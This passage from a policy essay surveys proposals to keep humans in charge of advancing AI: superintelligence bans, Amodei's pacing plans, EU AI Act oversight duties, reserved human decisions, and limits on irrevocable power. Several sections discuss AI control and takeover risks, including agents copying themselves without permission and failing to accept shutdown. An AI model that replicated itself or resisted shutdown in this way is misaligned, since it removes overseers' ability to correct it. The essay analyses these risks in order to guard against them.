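Such a ban would stop developers from creating machines too intelligent for anyone to steer, but it would not stop gradual disempowerment, because companies could still replace their staff with systems that fell short of superintelligence. It would also forgo any good a superintelligence could have done in the meantime, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, expected any reasonable version to have little effect on AI development for the next few years. The ban could become a formality if the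 government that wanted to lift it also chose the scientists whose agreement was required. Neither the United States nor China has enacted such a ban.

In a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The letter initially had 1,134 signers, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Developing the tools would require little sacrifice, but they would help only if governments used them.

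Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did ask for a slowdown, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He was worried by AI's growing role in building its successors and by that summer's attack on Hugging Face. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

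- outside evaluators working inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt to co-ordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

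On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A wait sets a minimum time between generations of models. However fast the machines work, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait allows four. This limit would matter little while each generation took many months to develop, but a great deal if a model could build its successor overnight. A wait does not limit how much each generation improves, and older models could continue the research in the meantime. An expert quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says nothing in Amodei's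 plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has released four new models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has therefore slowed down while its rival has not. In the example above, a firm in that position earns nothing, though Anthropic's situation is not that severe.

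Critics expect the rules to become formalities. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. He also says evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, says the only federal bill Anthropic had lobbied for would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says he will make passing his proposals one of his top priorities, and Anthropic's lobbying over the next year should show how serious he is.

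### Decisions reserved for people

A slower pace alone would not keep people involved in decisions that machines can already make. Moon and Boudreaux, who modelled the loss of agency in terms of decisive coalitions, recommend minimum levels of human participation in government, armed forces and critical infrastructure. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, AI systems could hold at most two seats if every majority had to include at least one person, and at most one seat if every majority had to include at least two.

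They also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. A benefits office might switch off its software for one week a year and count how many cases staff decided and how many they got wrong. Work would slow that week, and the office would have to keep paying people to maintain skills it rarely used. But if those skills were disappearing, the office would find out while somebody could still teach them.

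Rules of this kind are only recommendations for now. They address the transfer of decisions to machines, but they would become a formality if the committee members approved whatever an AI proposed.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be made aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. When a system identifies somebody by face or another physical trait, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

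These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for many systems and to August 2028 for systems built into products covered by other safety laws, according to The National Law Review.

The main drawback of oversight is the time it takes, which is also the most likely reason for it to fail. An official who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Allowing ten minutes for each would take more than four officials. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* warns that people in this position may remain legally responsible while controlling very little. Article 14 gives them the right tools but doesn't guarantee them a fixed amount of time to use them.

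Generals would have even less time. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. An officer who presses a button within three seconds of being told to would meet that standard. VOA reports that neither government included the agreement in its written statements. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments defined which decisions people must make.

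### Power that nobody could take back

A different approach is to let machines do a great deal, as long as people can reverse the arrangement. Anthropic takes this approach in its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. The company expects to give AI systems more autonomy as people come to trust them. But it considers granting them high-stakes power that people could never revoke a much larger step. It says such decisions call for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid them for now wherever possible.

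This proposal addresses the recovery test for passengerhood more directly than the proposals above, although it falls short of a prohibition. It also has a drawback, because power that is hard to revoke can be useful. Governments make judges hard to dismiss so that judges can rule against them, and an AI that monitored a treaty between two rival countries might need similar protection from both.

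People could also lose the ability to take power back from AI even if nobody had granted it permanently. A country might keep the legal right to dismiss the AI that ran its electricity grid, but be unable to use that right because nobody could prevent blackouts without it. A rule against irrevocable grants would therefore be a formality without something like Moon and Boudreaux's tests. Anthropic's constitution applies only to Anthropic, which can rewrite it, and doesn't cover some models that the company trains for specialised uses.

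Machines that copied themselves without permission could be especially hard to recall. Rana and Singh want regulators to look for complete evolutionary loops in AI systems, and they propose several controls on the copies. Each version of an agent would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and no agent could deploy itself without supervision. Someone other than the developer would log the agent's riskiest actions. Developers would also have to show that the agent still accepted shutdown in conditions unlike those in its training.

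These rules are meant to keep AI's reproduction under human control, so that natural selection among machines never takes over. They would burden many harmless businesses, since ordinary software often starts extra copies of itself when demand rises. They would work much better for agents on a company's own servers than for published models, because anyone who has downloaded a model can remove the signature check. The proposal is a short letter to a scientific journal, and regulators would still have to write the actual regulations.

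### AI that represents one person

People might also keep some influence if each had an AI that acted only for them. Unlike the loyal adviser discussed earlier, it could file an appeal, negotiate a contract or object to a planning decision in its owner's name. The aim would be to keep institutions from becoming less responsive as they automated. The Dutch families falsely accused of benefit fraud might have fared better if each could have contested the decision at once with expert help.

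In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that citizens should have a right to use AI when they deal with actions of the state, according to the commentary *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that new laws would not be enough to control a government equipped with superintelligence, and that the public would also need AI to help with oversight and enforcement.

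Representatives would be expensive if they had to match what ministries and corporations could afford. They could also overwhelm the institutions they dealt with. If a million people's representatives each lodged ten objections to a new tax, the ministry would need AI to answer all ten million. People might then learn the result of an argument between machines without having followed any of it.

The company that ran the representative could also change it so that it no longer served the person it represented. A law could impose duties like those a lawyer owes a client, such as not working for the other side. Many people already use chatbots to write complaints and appeals, but they have no guarantee that the chatbot is acting only for them.

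### Postponing the lasting choices

Some philosophers would postpone deciding what part machines should play in the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then enter a *long reflection*, during which people would work out what kind of future is best before making any irreversible choice. He guesses that this could be worth spending centuries on. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue meanwhile.

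William MacAskill uses *viatopia* for a state of society that is on course for a very good future but, unlike a utopia, has not settled what that future is. Such a society would try to keep its options open, avoid catastrophe and improve how it makes collective decisions.

Both ideas are meant to stop one generation, or its machines, from permanently settling everyone's future too early. Unlike Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, they leave the thinking to living people. But someone would have to stop anyone unwilling to wait. The economist Robin Hanson objects that this would take a world government strong enough to prevent large changes of every kind, and that this government might come to like the delay for its own sake.

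The reflection could also become a formality if people asked machines what to think. Philosophers who consulted the same few models for centuries might well agree, but it would be hard to tell whether they had discovered something or just absorbed it from the models. No government has adopted either idea.

### Whether people ought to stay in charge

Even a proposal that worked might be a mistake. People have used their power to start wars and enslave one another, and a rule that kept them in charge would protect bad rulers as well as good ones.

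Delaying advanced AI to keep people in charge could also lead to deaths that the AI would have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths. To save as many living people, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. People who become passengers survive, so preventing that outcome would not save any lives. Someone who wanted a delay for that reason alone would have to value humanity's influence very highly.

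One reply is that better medicine doesn't require people to give up control. A hospital can use an AI's discoveries without letting the AI decide who governs the country, and Scher and colleagues' ban would leave existing AI systems in use. The trade-off exists only if the cures depend on systems that nobody can yet control.

People can also correct bad human government. A machine that governed well could keep its position by winning the vote every 30 years, so people would lose little by holding one. If it governed badly, the vote might be their only way to remove it. They might foolishly dismiss a good machine, but they could also reinstate it. This reply is strong for ordinary misgovernment but weaker for a nuclear war or a dictator with an army of obedient machines, since people might never recover from either.

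The other main objection is that the means of controlling AI could give enormous power to whoever holds them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies keep out newcomers. Scher and colleagues' agreement shows how concentrated that power could become, because its governing council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. They admit that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more.

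The objection is much stronger against giving people the power to command machines than against giving them only the power to stop them. An official who can shut down a data centre could threaten to do so to extort money or favours, but could not order the machines inside to arrest the opposition. Inspectors and regulators mostly need the power to stop things, so a law could give them only that power.

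Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a safeguard against the people who give AI its orders. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic itself, just as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. This might restore some of the protection that people would lose when machines replaced soldiers. But Claude would have to judge which orders were illegitimate, and a machine that can overrule its owners on that question has some political power.

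Dividing control among several institutions would rely less on the judgement of any one official or machine, but the results depend heavily on how many institutions must agree to block a project. Suppose five independent bodies review every major AI project, and each wrongly objects to one good project in ten. If any one of them could stop a project, they would block about 41% of the good ones. If three had to object, they would block fewer than 1%, but a government that controlled three of the five could then approve whatever it liked.
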